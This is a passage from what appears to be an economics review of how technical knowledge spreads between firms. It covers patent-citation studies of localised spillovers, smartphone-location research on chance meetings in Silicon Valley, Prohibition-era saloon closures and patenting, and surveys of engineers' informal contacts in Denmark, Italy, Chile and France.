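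Engineers in California must still keep their former employer's trade secrets. As Marx and colleagues note in a policy brief, every state forbids departing employees to reveal them. In 1999 Gilson worried that courts might give this duty the effect of a non-compete agreement through a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge bar someone from a job he could not do without using his old employer's secrets. A California appeal court rejected the doctrine in 2002. An engineer at one of San Francisco's AI companies can therefore start work at a competitor the next day, but his old employer can sue if he uses its secrets there, even if he had only memorized them.

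## Patent citations as evidence of local knowledge flow

Saxenian's interviews and the figures on job changes describe how Silicon Valley's engineers behaved, but not how much technical knowledge stayed near where it arose. Conversations rarely leave a record that researchers can consult years later, but they can consult patents, which list earlier patents and where their own inventors live.

A patent citation is a patent's reference to an earlier patent. Applicants in the United States must tell the patent office about any earlier work they know to be relevant, and the examiner searches for more. The citations help determine what the new patent covers, since nobody can claim what an earlier patent already disclosed. Economists also read citations as a sign that the later inventor learned something from the earlier one. If inventors learn more easily from people nearby, citations should come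 disproportionately from the cited inventor's own area.

### Matching each citation with a control

A simple count of local citations would be misleading because inventors in the same industry tend to live near one another. Many citations to a San Jose chip patent will come from San Jose even if chip designers there never speak to each other. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) introduced a way around this problem that most later researchers have either adopted or disputed.

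Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) began with 950 patents from 1975 and 1,450 from 1980, and collected the roughly 10,000 later patents that had cited them by the end of 1989. They matched each citing patent with a control, a patent in the same technology class with an application date no more than a month earlier or later. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the original patent. Researchers looking for spillovers exclude companies' citations of their own patents, because these don't show that a company learned from anyone else.

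Suppose inventors near San Jose patent a way of cooling computer processors, and 20 later patents from other companies cite it. Six of the 20 come from the San Jose area. The researcher matches each citing patent with a control patent, and four of the 20 controls also come from the San Jose area. The industry's concentration there therefore accounts for about four of the six local citations. The other two are evidence that knowledge passes more easily between neighbours.

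Jaffe and colleagues found that citations were more likely than the controls to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the cited patent. The effect was particularly significant for metropolitan areas, and it faded as the cited patent got older. In *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied the same kind of control to patents from 1976. They found that 8.1 per cent of citing patents came from the cited patent's metropolitan area, compared with 3.5 per cent of controls.

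### The dispute over the controls

The method works only if the controls come from inventors doing similar work to the citing inventors. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that a technology class is too broad to ensure this. In the San Jose example, the class might cover printers and keyboards as well as processors. If printer makers mostly live elsewhere, too few of the controls will come from San Jose. A researcher who took the controls only from patents on cooling processors might find that six of the 20 came from San Jose, and the effect would vanish.

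Thompson and Fox-Kean therefore matched patents by subclass, a much finer division, and required each control to share a subclass with both the citing and the cited patent. The effect disappeared for states and metropolitan areas, although American inventors still cited American patents more than expected from the controls. But close matches are hard to find, and the study started with 18,551 citing patents but had only 2,122 controls for its main result.

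Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) replied in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, disputing both the assumptions and the interpretation of the new results. They saw no systematic evidence that patents in the same subclass are closer in technology. Patent examiners had created about 150,000 subclasses to keep up with changing technology, and kept revising them. The strictest controls are also open to doubt because an inventor who lives near the cited inventor and works on the same narrow problem may well have learned from him without citing him. Counting that inventor as a control would hide some of the local learning that the test is meant to find.

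In *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (2013; journal version 2014), Murata, Nakajima and colleagues thought that both sides had measured geography too crudely. A test by state treats a citation between Boston and New Haven like one between Boston and Los Angeles, because both cross a state line. They measured the distance between the towns where inventors lived for nearly 650,000 citing patents, and tested each technology class separately. Citations were unusually concentrated at one or more distances in more than 70 per cent of 384 classes with broad controls, and in about a third of 360 classes with subclass controls.

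Murata and colleagues used a 5 per cent significance level, so chance would produce about 18 classes with concentrated citations out of 360, and they found more than 100. They could also explain why Thompson and Fox-Kean had found no effect. In more than 10 per cent of classes, the citations were more spread out than the controls, and these classes offset the concentrated ones in a pooled test. When Murata and colleagues pooled the classes and tested by state and metropolitan area, they also found no effect with subclass controls.

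However, their result covers fairly long distances. More than half of the concentrated classes showed the effect within about 200 km, but some showed it only farther away, up to about 1,200 km. Engineers who live 200 km apart do not often meet after work. The share of classes also does not measure how many extra citations each class had.

Murata and colleagues then tested how bad the matching would have to be to overturn their finding. They allowed for hidden similarity that made the odds of citing the original patent up to 25 times higher for the actual citing patent than for a control. In the least favourable case, more than half of the classes still showed localisation. This would not persuade someone who accepts only subclass controls, but a third of the classes show localisation even with those controls.

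### How large the effect is now

Kwon and colleagues repeated both kinds of matching with far larger samples. They used all the relevant American patents from 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006 and about ten years of citations to each group. They assigned every American inventor to one of 17 large metropolitan areas or to the rest of a state. The table shows the percentage of patents that came from the cited patent's area.

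| Year of cited patents | Citing patents | Controls from the same class | Strictest controls | Share of local citations beyond the strictest controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 9 |
| 1986 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 32 |
| 1996 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 32 |
| 2006 | 14.1 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 33 |

Thompson and Fox-Kean were right about the patents they studied, all from January 1976. With the strictest controls, the difference for 1976 is too small to distinguish from chance. It is statistically significant for every later group, and about a third of local citations remain after controlling for where the industry is located. The result also held when Kwon and colleagues looked only at the most heavily cited patents.

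The figure of a third is approximate. Kwon and colleagues found strict controls for only 43 per cent of the 2006 group's citing patents but calculated the local citation rate from all the citing patents. If close matches are easier to find in crowded fields, and inventors in crowded fields live closer together, the strict controls would be too local and the true effect would be larger.

The effect also varies by industry. For mechanical patents from 2006, there was almost no difference, with 14.9 per cent of citing patents and 14.4 per cent of the strictest controls coming from the same area. For computers and communications, the figures were 12.8 and 8.0 per cent.

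These data also allow a rough check on Saxenian's comparison of Silicon Valley and Route 128, though only for whole states. Among patents from 1986, 19.5 per cent of citations to Californian patents came from California, compared with 14.5 per cent of the strictest controls. For Massachusetts the figures were 6.0 and 4.3 per cent. California had more local citation, but the excess over the controls was about a quarter of local citations there and slightly more in Massachusetts. This measure does not show that Californian engineers were much more open with their neighbours. In the 2006 group the excess had grown to 13 percentage points in California and about 5 in Massachusetts, but it was still a larger share of local citations in Massachusetts.

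### Why nearby inventors cite one another

Even the strictest matching can show only that inventors learn more from people nearby, not how they learn it. An engineer who moves across town to a competitor may go on citing his old employer's patents, including those he invented. A researcher who looks only at company names will count this as a spillover between firms. Murata and colleagues therefore left out citations in which the same inventor appeared on both patents, but this does not exclude an engineer's citations to his former colleagues' patents, which he may know from working with them.

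In 2009, Stefano Breschi and Francesco Lissoni used joint patents to trace which inventors were connected through past work. If Ann has shared a patent with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ann and Carla are linked even if they work for different firms. Once they accounted for these links and for inventors' moves between firms, living nearby had a much smaller effect on citations. The citations are local largely because inventors who change employers seldom move far. This agrees with Almeida and Kogut's finding that semiconductor engineers' job moves were connected with the local spread of knowledge.

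Conversation may still be important. Two engineers who once shared a patent and now work for rivals are likely to phone each other for help, so removing the citations between them also removes some know-how trading from the data. But the result does rule out the idea that inventors benefit much from living in the right city if they haven't worked with anyone there.

Diemer and Regan (2021, *No Inventor Is an Island*) looked for the effect of friends and acquaintances, as well as colleagues, on patent citations. They used the number of Facebook friendships between each pair of American counties to measure how closely people in the two places were connected. As controls they used citations added by patent examiners, whose choices do not depend on whom the inventor knows. They also accounted for joint patents and inventors' moves.

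Patents from counties with many friendships between them were more likely to cite each other. A pair of counties at the 75th percentile of connection was 1.1 percentage points more likely to have such a citation than a similar pair at the 25th. Once Diemer and Regan controlled for friendships and professional ties, the distance between two counties had no significant effect overall, although it still mattered for patents less than three years old. Friendships mattered most to new or inexperienced patent holders, who presumably have fewer professional contacts.

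The Facebook friendships are between people in general, and very few of them can be between inventors. Diemer and Regan suggest that knowledge may spread through chance meetings and referrals, or because people hear about market opportunities in places where they have friends. They also found that friendships became more important after the early 2000s. But Facebook was founded only in 2004, so the friendship counts must describe the later years better than the earlier ones, which could produce part of that increase. They could compare only different counties, so their study doesn't show whether friendship explains citations between neighbours in the same county.

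State borders affect citations too. Belenzon and Schankerman (2010), in *Spreading the Word*, found that citations to university patents fell sharply with distance up to about 100 miles and were much less common across a state border than within the state at the same distance. Distance also limited citations to the universities' scientific publications, but state borders did not. Crossing a state border does not make conversation harder, so the border effect on patents probably has another cause, such as how universities license their inventions or where their graduates take jobs.

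Balsmeier, Fleming and Lueck (2023) isolate personal contact in another way, without matched controls, by studying patents on which one of the inventors has died. The patent's text remains just as easy to read after the death, but nobody can ask that inventor about it. Any local citations lost because of the death must have depended on the inventor rather than on the document.

### Knowledge that travels inside companies

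Inventors benefit from living near one another, but their knowledge need not stay in the area. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* (Giroud, Liu and Mueller, 2024) reports that about 81 per cent of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other technology clusters. An engineer in Boston may learn something from a neighbour at another company and email it to colleagues in California.

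To test this, Giroud and colleagues compared plants in the same city, research field and year whose parent companies had inventors in different places. Plants did better when their parent had inventors in clusters where other firms employed many inventors in the same field. Doubling the number of other firms' inventors in these connected clusters raises a plant's patents per inventor by about 1.5 per cent. That effect is small, but clusters differ so much in size that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of connected clusters raises patents per inventor by 8.2 per cent and the plant's overall productivity by 4.7 per cent.

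Giroud and colleagues found that a company's plants gained from another cluster's growth if the company had inventors there, but not if it had only a factory there. This suggests that someone on site has to understand what neighbouring firms know. The gains did not shrink with distance, and they remained when the researchers excluded clusters within 500 miles. As the connected clusters grew, a larger share of the plants' patent citations also went to other firms in those clusters.

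These results suggest that knowledge passes between companies mainly over short distances and then travels long distances within them. A company with no office in Silicon Valley may therefore learn less from its rivals there than one with a small laboratory in the area. But the estimates cannot separate knowledge gained through conversation from knowledge gained through hiring, since a laboratory in Silicon Valley can also recruit its neighbours' engineers.

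### What citations cannot trace

Inventors often learn of the patents they cite only when someone else finds them. Diemer and Regan report that examiners add about 60 per cent of all citations. They also summarise a 2002 survey by Jaffe and colleagues, in which a similar share of inventors said they had learned of the earlier patent while applying for their own, or had never heard of it until the survey. Only about 5 per cent had learned of it by communicating directly with its inventor, though more than 30 per cent had heard of it by word of mouth or seen a presentation or demonstration.

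Examiners' citations probably make knowledge look less local than it is. Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, found that citations added by American inventors were 25 per cent more likely than those added by examiners to match the state or metropolitan area of the patent. If, for example, 10 per cent of inventors' citations and 8 per cent of examiners' citations were local, and examiners added 60 per cent of all citations, the overall rate would be 8.8 per cent, below the rate for inventors alone. Jaffe and colleagues and Thompson and Fox-Kean used data on patents from before 2000, which do not record who added each citation.

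Thompson also avoids the dispute over technology classes by comparing inventors' and examiners' citations in the same patent. But an inventor may deliberately leave out a neighbour's patent that threatens his application. If the examiner then adds it, the comparison treats a real case of local learning as a control.

A citation may also record something a company paid for. Most of the citations in Fadeev's study came from business partners, and suppliers often set up close to their customers, so paid relationships could produce local citations without any informal exchange. Murata and colleagues acknowledge that citations may reflect market transactions, but follow the convention of treating citations as spillovers.

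The largest gap in patent citations is the know-how that nobody patents. An engineer who explains how to stop a caster from jamming leaves no trace in the patent records. Tacit knowledge is harder to send over a distance than a published document, so know-how may well be more local than citations suggest. But the minimill engineers often traded know-how by telephone with people in other regions. To find out what local contact contributes, researchers need a record of who met whom. Economists have since obtained one for Silicon Valley from smartphone location data.

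## Chance meetings measured with phone records and Prohibition

A smartphone estimates its position every 5 to 10 minutes, usually to within about 20 metres, and shares the estimate with apps that have permission to use it. SafeGraph bought these records from popular apps for roughly 50 million American phones between September 2016 and November 2017. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used them in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* to ask whether Silicon Valley firms whose workers crossed paths more often also cited each other's patents more often.

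### From phone locations to meetings

Atkin and colleagues defined Silicon Valley as the area within 50 miles of Stanford University, which includes San Francisco and Oakland. They listed 18,360 offices and other sites there belonging to firms that patent. They counted a phone's owner as a worker at one of these sites if the phone appeared there in at least 20 different hours of a month. This gave them about 51,500 workers, fewer than three per site, because the records cover only about a fifth of smartphone users.

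They checked their worker counts against government figures for jobs in each neighbourhood. The government figures explained 72 per cent of the variation in the phone counts for professional and technical services, but only 12 per cent for the information sector, which includes software publishers and is very important to the region.

Atkin and colleagues divided the region into squares about 152 metres across, roughly a city block, and counted a meeting when two workers from different buildings each spent at least 10 minutes in the same square during the same half-hour. Some firms' phones report their location more often than others', so the researchers divided the number of meetings by the number possible among the phones recorded in each half-hour. Suppose the records show three phones from one office and two from another in each of 100 half-hours. There are six possible pairs each time,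 or 600 possible meetings. If all five people are in the same café for one of those half-hours, that counts as six meetings, and the probability of meeting is 1 per cent.

They then collected citations from 16,223 patent applications filed between March 2017 and May 2018. Applications seldom show which office an invention came from, but they give each inventor's home town. If most of a firm's workers who live in Palo Alto go to its Mountain View office, most of the citations by its Palo Alto inventors count towards that office.

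### Predicting meetings from the neighbours

If an engineer at Apple finds a useful Google patent and arranges to meet its inventor, the data will show a meeting and a citation, but the meeting did not cause the citation. Firms that work on similar things may also choose to locate near one another, and their workers may like the same restaurants.

Atkin and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that separates cause from association. They predicted how often workers at two firms would meet from how often workers at neighbouring firms met. For example, the headquarters of Apple, Google and Intel were about equally far apart. But if people who work near Apple and Google tend to spend their evenings around Palo Alto, while people who work near Intel go to San Jose, Apple's workers will run into Google's more often than Intel's. A caterer's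 staff near Apple will also run into a medical equipment maker's staff near Google more often than they run into staff at firms near Intel. The caterer and the equipment maker have nothing to learn from each other, so their workers' meetings reflect where people live, shop and travel.

The neighbouring firms had to be within a kilometre of the original two, in industries that never cited each other and hardly traded with each other. These conditions ruled out 55 per cent of the possible pairs. Atkin and colleagues also ignored the neighbours' meetings within 5 km of either original office, in case a firm had chosen its site for the lunch spots nearby or a café had opened to serve the two firms' staff. They controlled for distance, travel time and differences in the workers' income, education and race. They were therefore comparing pairs of offices that are equally far apart and have similar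 staff, but whose workers have different chances of running into each other.

### Fewer meetings, fewer citations

The estimates imply that cutting meetings between firms by a quarter would reduce citations by 7.9 per cent. In a simpler comparison, the link between distance and citations shrank by about 62 per cent once Atkin and colleagues accounted for meetings. Much of the tendency to cite nearby firms therefore seems to come from meeting people who work at them.

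The final estimate of the link between meetings and citations was about twice as large as the uncorrected one, although correcting for arranged meetings should have lowered it. The likely reason is that phones measure meetings badly, and random measurement error makes links look weaker than they are. To check this, Atkin and colleagues divided the map like a chessboard and used meetings on the black squares to predict those on the white ones. This corrects for random error but not for arranged meetings, and it raised the estimate by 89 per cent. The neighbour method, which corrects for both, raised it by only 54 per cent before they added the other controls. The gap is about what one would expect if some meetings happened because firms were already interested in each other's work.

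Another result supports the idea that the inventors' own contacts matter. When Atkin and colleagues divided each firm's citations equally among its offices, instead of assigning them to the offices where the inventors probably worked, the estimate fell by about half.

However, fewer than one in 500 pairs of establishments had any citation between them, so the 7.9 per cent is a change in something rare. The study also compares pairs of firms over a single 15-month period. It relates citations to meetings about six months earlier, but the result was almost the same with no delay, so the study cannot connect a particular meeting with a later patent.

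Another possibility is that meetings mainly affect whom inventors cite. An engineer who often runs into Google's staff may cite Google where she would otherwise have cited Intel. In that case, fewer meetings would redirect citations, and the region would lose less than 7.9 per cent. Atkin and colleagues think this less likely because applicants must disclose all the relevant earlier work they know of. But that rule does not show what an engineer would have learned from someone else if she had missed the meeting.

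### A quarter of office workers at home

Some people in the phone records worked at home on some days and in the office on others. On office days, they were nearly five times as likely as on home days to meet someone else who was at the office. Atkin and colleagues used these differences to estimate what would happen if more people worked at home permanently. They allowed for some new encounters near home, such as when people go out to buy lunch.

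| Share of office workers at home | Fall in meetings | Fall in citations |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 17.3% | 5.2% |
| Half | 35.1% | 11.8% |

This is a rough calculation from data collected before the pandemic. It assumes that people who work at home stay in Silicon Valley and do not otherwise change their habits. Meetings would fall further if they moved away, and less if they made an effort to see people. The calculation also uses people's usual days at home to predict the effects of permanent remote work, although someone who still goes to the office twice a week can see acquaintances on those days.

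### Chance meetings and planned ones

A chance meeting happens because people are in the same place at the same time, not because they arranged it. Atkin and colleagues count a meeting as chance even if an engineer went to a bar hoping to run into someone useful, since he did not know who would be there. They suspect that few valuable chance meetings are between strangers, and that more often an engineer in a queue sees a former colleague who now works for another firm. This fits Breschi and Lissoni's finding that people who have worked together account for much of the tendency of citations to be local.

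The phone data cannot show whether a meeting was planned. The neighbour method should mostly pick up chance meetings, but a convenient café between two offices could also lead people to arrange meetings there. If planned meetings are more useful than chance ones, they could account for much of the measured effect.

To test this, Atkin and colleagues made two predictions, one from neighbours' meetings between 9 am and 6 pm on weekdays and one from their meetings at all other times. Places that are convenient during the working day should affect planned business meetings more than places people visit at weekends do. If people learn more from planned meetings, and the method is picking those meetings up, the weekday prediction should give a larger effect.

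The evening and weekend estimate was about 24 per cent higher than the comparison estimate, but a gap at least that large would arise by luck more than a quarter of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.282). Atkin and colleagues conclude that either planned and chance meetings are equally useful or their method picks up only chance meetings. Either way, the estimate measures the value of chance meetings.

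The test supports this conclusion only weakly, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. When meetings close to the offices were included again, the weekday estimate became the higher of the two by about 25 per cent, as one would expect if planned meetings were more useful and the method now included some. That difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.158).

### Two phones on the same block

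Two people on the same city block may be in different shops or on different floors of an apartment building. Keith Chen, one of the study's economists, acknowledges in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Role of Chance Encounters in Silicon Valley Innovation* that he cannot prove that two people in the same coffee house ever spoke. The study did not observe conversations, so the recorded meetings are a proxy for how likely people were to talk. The proxy works if people who are often in the same places also talk more often, which is plausible.

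The phone records also do not show what people talked about. Patents and published applications are public, so an engineer who tells a friend about one is not giving away a secret. The fall in citations might therefore come entirely from fewer conversations about public work, rather than from less know-how trading. The study cannot show whether the person who gave the information got anything back, so it cannot separate trading from leakage.

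Some of the effect may come from hiring. Atkin and colleagues found that a 1 per cent fall in the probability of meeting was associated with about 1.15 per cent fewer job moves between two buildings. When they controlled for these moves, the effect on citations did not change. But their data covered only moves that people in the sample made during the 15 months, so the control would miss an engineer who had changed jobs in 2014 and was still citing his old colleagues.

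### Counties that lost their saloons

Prohibition provides a different kind of test because it closed places where people met. Many US states banned alcohol before the national ban in 1920. Before a state ban, counties could usually decide whether to allow saloons. A state ban therefore closed the saloons in "wet" counties but changed little in "dry" ones, which had none. In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) compared patenting in the two groups before and after the state bans.

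Men from different firms in the same trade met in saloons to talk shop, much as engineers later did in Silicon Valley's bars. Some saloons had names like "Mechanics' Exchange". Many inventors of the time were machinists, carpenters and other skilled workers, the kind of people who went to saloons.

A county that was turning against alcohol might have been changing in other ways that affected invention. Andrews therefore used only counties that had been consistently wet or dry for at least five years, and in his main sample also required that they had voted the same way in the state referendum. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before the bans. Afterwards it fell by 8 to 18 per cent in the formerly wet counties relative to the dry ones, depending on the sample and the measure. In the main sample, the fall was about 3.7 patents a year per million residents, from a starting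 level of 24. The fall was largest in the first three years, and patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years. People had probably found other places to meet by then, including illegal bars.

### Whether it was the talk

Closing the saloons also changed how much people drank, where they spent their money and perhaps where they chose to live. Andrews looked for signs that these changes, and not the loss of conversation, explained the fall:

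- Women seldom went to saloons, and their patenting did not fall.
- Patents by people with Irish or German surnames, whose communities had many saloons, fell by 9 per cent. Among groups that drank more in private, such as Scandinavians and Italians, the fall was 1.4 per cent, too small to distinguish from no change.
- Patenting fell less in counties with more restaurant workers, where people presumably had other places to meet. Counties with more barbers or clergy showed a similar but less certain pattern.
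- Patenting fell about as much where a state banned only saloons as where it banned drinking altogether.
- Failed referendums on prohibition had no effect, so a rise in anti-alcohol feeling was probably not the cause.

He also found no sign that other businesses closed faster in the wet counties or that more people moved away. Many state bans came during the First World War, but the result was similar when he left out the war years.

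These checks make drink and a general economic slump unlikely explanations. They do less to rule out the loss of the saloon's other services. Saloonkeepers cashed pay cheques, gave credit, took messages and helped men find work. A machinist who lost his source of credit might have given up on an invention even if he lost no useful conversations. Women and the ethnic groups that avoided saloons would also have lost less of this help, so comparing them with saloon-goers cannot separate the effect of losing these services from the effect of losing conversation.

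The patents also do not show whether the men who talked worked for rival firms, or whether they shared information that belonged to their employers. A carpenter who heard about a new tool from a customer at the next table may have learned something no firm had tried to keep secret.

### New partners and new kinds of invention

Andrews has revised the study since 2021, and the two versions have conflicting results on whom inventors worked with after the saloons closed. Andrews (2023) summarizes the later results in *Bar Talk*.

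| Result in formerly wet counties | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patenting | 8–18% | 13–35% |
| Time to recover | 4–6 years | 5–6 years |
| Work with earlier partners | Declined | Continued at a similar rate |
| Work with new partners | Became relatively more common | Became harder for experienced inventors to find |
| Kinds of invention | Moved away from the county's usual fields | Moved away from the county's usual fields |

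In the 2021 version, patents by pairs who had worked together before the ban fell by about 6.5 per cent and showed no sign of recovering, although the later figures are imprecise. The 2023 summary reports nearly the opposite, that old partnerships survived and new ones suffered. Until this conflict is resolved, neither result reliably shows what happens to partnerships when people lose a place to meet.

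In both versions, total patenting recovered, but not everything returned to how it was. In the 2021 version, patents in the field that had been most common in each county before the ban fell by about 12 per cent and stayed down. According to the 2023 summary, people who had patented before the ban had not returned to their earlier rate within five years, so other inventors must have made up the difference. A region's patenting can therefore recover even if many of the people who relied on the old contacts still patent less than before.

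In the 2021 version of the paper, patents by lone inventors fell by about as much as joint patents, which suggests that men not only met partners in saloons but also picked up ideas there that they then worked on alone.

### When cities banned gatherings in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 provides less support for the idea that meeting in person matters for invention. American cities closed schools, banned public gatherings and isolated the sick, some for much longer than others. Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues (2020), in *Lockdowns and Innovation*, compared patenting in 50 large cities. In cities where the measures added up to more than 90 days, patenting did not fall during the pandemic relative to the other cities, and afterwards it was 7 to 12 per cent higher.

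This does not necessarily contradict Andrews. Most of the measures lasted only weeks, and closing schools, the most common one, would hardly have stopped inventors from talking. Men who could not meet for a month could return to the same places afterward, whereas a state ban closed the saloons for good. Berkes and colleagues suggest that longer restrictions may also have helped businesses survive the pandemic, which could have outweighed any loss of conversation. Every city in their sample had at least 28 days of restrictions, so the study cannot show how much its inventors would have patented without restrictions.

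## What wireless engineers in northern Denmark learned from informal contacts

Phone records and patent counts can show that people from different firms met, but not what they told each other. To find out, Dahl and Pedersen asked engineers at the wireless communications firms around Aalborg, in northern Denmark (*Knowledge Flows through Informal Contacts in Industrial Clusters*).

The cluster had about 35 firms and 3,900 employees. It grew out of a company that made radios for fishing boats, whose engineers left to start their own firms. By the late 1990s Ericsson, Nokia, Motorola and Siemens had research offices there. Earlier researchers interviewed managers and found that technical staff borrowed test equipment from people at other firms and phoned former colleagues about small problems, although management disapproved. Many people in the region believed these contacts explained the cluster's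 rapid growth.

### Who replied and what they had learned

In late 2001 Dahl, Pedersen and two colleagues approached the 25 firms in the local industry association. Managers at 19 agreed to pass a questionnaire to staff with degrees in engineering or computer science. Of the 791 people who received it, 346 (44 per cent) replied anonymously. The respondents' average age was 33, and about three-quarters worked in research and development.

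Dahl and Pedersen defined an informal contact as someone at another firm in the cluster whom the engineer knew socially, outside any formal agreement between the firms. They asked each engineer whether he had such a contact, whether he had learned anything from that person that he used in his current job, and if so, what. Østergaard (2009), in *Knowledge Flows Through Social Networks in a Cluster*, reanalysed the replies and gave the numbers behind the percentages.

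| Engineers who | Number | Share of all 346 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an informal contact at another local firm | 260 | 75% |
| Learned something useful for their work from it | 107 | 31% |
| Learned general knowledge | 85 | 25% |
| Learned technical details of new products | 33 | 10% |
| Learned technical details of standard equipment | 19 | 5% |
| Rated what they learned as of medium value | 57 | 16% |
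| Rated what they learned as of high value | 9 | 3% |

(Engineers could choose more than one kind of knowledge.)

Dahl and Pedersen tested a claim by Breschi and Lissoni (2001), in *Localised knowledge spillovers vs. innovative milieux*, that engineers at different firms exchange only "small ideas" and, out of loyalty, withhold whatever matters to their employer. They concluded that it was wrong. Almost a third of the engineers who learned anything useful learned about new products, which firms presumably want to protect, and more than 60 per cent said what they learned was of medium or high value.

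Only nine of 346 engineers learned something they considered highly valuable. Thirty-one per cent learned something they could use, and that share falls to 14 per cent if the people who did not reply learned nothing useful. The "new products" they heard about may have been a supplier's components or phones already in the shops. The contacts could work for suppliers or customers as well as competitors, and Dahl and Pedersen did not ask what the engineers gave in return, so the survey does not show whether they were trading know-how or leaking it.

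The survey refutes the strict version of Breschi and Lissoni's claim, since it is unlikely that all 33 engineers heard only what was already public. It gives less support to the idea that such talk drives a cluster's growth. But a tenth of engineers is a lot for a firm trying to keep a secret. The cluster had about 1,000 engineers, so if those who replied were typical, roughly 95 of them had learned technical details of new products from someone at another firm.

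### Former colleagues and long acquaintance

Of the engineers with informal contacts, 66 per cent were in touch with former colleagues, 50 per cent with former classmates and 47 per cent with private friends. Among engineers who changed jobs often, 78 per cent had at least one informal contact, compared with 75 per cent of those who moved less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Working on joint projects seems to matter more than moving between firms. Of the engineers who had taken part in a joint project with another local firm, 87 per cent had an informal contact, compared with 73 per cent of the rest. In Østergaard's analysis, their odds of learning something useful were also about 2.3 times as high, other things being equal. Being in touch with former colleagues raised the odds by nearly as much, but that result is less informative because the comparison includes engineers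 with no contacts, who could not have learned anything from one.

Engineers who had worked in the cluster for at least three years were more likely to have a contact than newcomers (82 against 68 per cent), but only slightly more likely to learn something useful from it. Among those who did, 71 per cent of the experienced engineers rated what they learned as of medium or high value, compared with 50 per cent of newcomers. Dahl and Pedersen attribute this to experienced engineers knowing whom to ask.

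Østergaard found no significant link between years since graduation and the value of what engineers learned. But he controlled for whether they were in touch with former colleagues, and experience may help by giving them former colleagues to contact. The evidence that acquaintance matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that experience matters in itself.

Of the research engineers with contacts, 36 per cent learned something useful, compared with 55 per cent of managers and 56 per cent of the few production engineers. Østergaard suggests that research engineers face problems so specific to their own firm that outsiders can seldom help.

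About 16 per cent of the engineers had a contract clause restricting work for competitors. Of these engineers, 63 per cent still had an informal contact, compared with 79 per cent of the others. Dahl and Pedersen take this difference as a sign that firms can limit contact. However, such a clause does not forbid telephone calls, so the lower figure may reflect employers that are secretive in general.

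### Closed circles among Brescia's mechanical engineers

Breschi and Lissoni also doubt that living near an expert is enough to learn from them. Engineers discuss technical problems in a jargon they pick up through practice, and a neighbour who doesn't know it will not understand even an open conversation. People who share the jargon can keep exchanging knowledge after they move apart. On this view, learning depends on belonging to the small group that shares it, which may include people abroad and leave out most of the town.

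Lissoni (2001), in *Knowledge codification and the geography of innovation*, studied such groups in the mechanical engineering cluster around Brescia, in northern Italy. By Dahl and Pedersen's summary, about 30 per cent of the engineers had any relationship with engineers at other firms, and 18 per cent discussed technical matters with them. Only about 4.5 per cent of the engineers, Østergaard reports, talked about current projects or exchanged specific suggestions. (Østergaard puts the first figure at 36 per cent, but the 4.5 per cent fits 30 better.)

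The circles in Brescia formed around individual firms and often grew out of successful business with customers and suppliers. Their members trusted one another but respected each firm's secrets. Jeremy Stein's model of conversations between competitors also predicts that good ideas will stay within small circles, though for a different reason.

Loyalty may not be the only reason the Brescia engineers disclosed so little. Many of their firms made customised products for narrow markets, so the details of one firm's project may have been useless to another. The cluster also covered four mature industries and a wider area, whereas the Aalborg firms shared one fast-changing technology and half of their engineers had studied at the same university. The two surveys used different questions, so their figures, 10 per cent in Aalborg and 4.5 per cent in Brescia, are only roughly comparable. Both surveys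 suggest that some engineers receive specific disclosures but most never do.

### Winemakers who turned to the same few neighbours

The Colchagua Valley in Chile has about 100 wine producers. For *When micro shapes the meso*, Giuliani and Bell (2004) interviewed the chief winemaker or cellarman at 32 of them, including all 28 that bottled wine under their own brand. They showed each interviewee a list of the other firms and asked which ones he would turn to for technical advice in a critical situation and which ones his own firm had helped. These questions were meant to capture help with real problems and exclude ordinary news.

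The advice passed mainly among 14 core firms. By Giuliani and Bell's measure, links among these firms were about 22 times as dense as links among the other 18, which occasionally got advice from the core but hardly ever from one another. Another 14 of the 32 firms were almost completely cut off from the exchange, although they grew grapes in the same valley.

Giuliani and Bell scored each firm's ability to use outside knowledge by its technical staff's education and experience, the number of firms they had previously worked for, and how much the firm experimented. Firms with higher scores gave and received more advice. This supports the idea that a firm must already know a lot to learn from its neighbours. But staff who have worked for many firms also have many former colleagues, so these contacts may explain part of the link.

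The more capable firms did not always give more advice than they received. Five of them gave advice to an average of about seven other firms and received it from four. Giuliani and Bell call these five technological gatekeepers, after the people in an organisation who follow outside technical sources and pass on what matters to their colleagues. Three other firms scored even higher on capability and had strong links outside the valley, but they took more advice from their neighbours than they gave. These three were mainly subsidiaries of large national wineries based elsewhere.

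The five generous firms were not getting the equal know-how in return that a steel manager would have expected. Giuliani and Bell suggest that they gained in another way, because Colchagua was trying to win a reputation abroad and better wine from one producer would help the others sell theirs. If so, ΔR, the extra rent from keeping a rival ignorant, was small or even negative. Giuliani and Bell did not test this explanation, but the sharing seems to be stable. Using several years of data from a Chilean wine cluster, Giuliani (2011), in *The Role of Technological Gatekeepers in the Growth of Industrial Clusters*, found that the most advanced firms kept passing knowledge to others.

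### How French researchers decide what to tell

Surveys can count disclosures but explain little about why an engineer tells one person something and refuses another. Bouty (1998), in *Gérez le paradoxe de vos laboratoires*, interviewed 38 industrial researchers from 13 firms in six industries and collected 118 accounts of past exchanges. She found that researchers make several judgements before sharing anything.

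Before sharing, a researcher asks himself whether it would harm his employer. Contracts are too general to settle this, so each researcher decides for himself. One would never discuss manufacturing processes, because firms in his field competed on them. Another saw no harm in discussing research topics, since all the large companies were working on the same ones.

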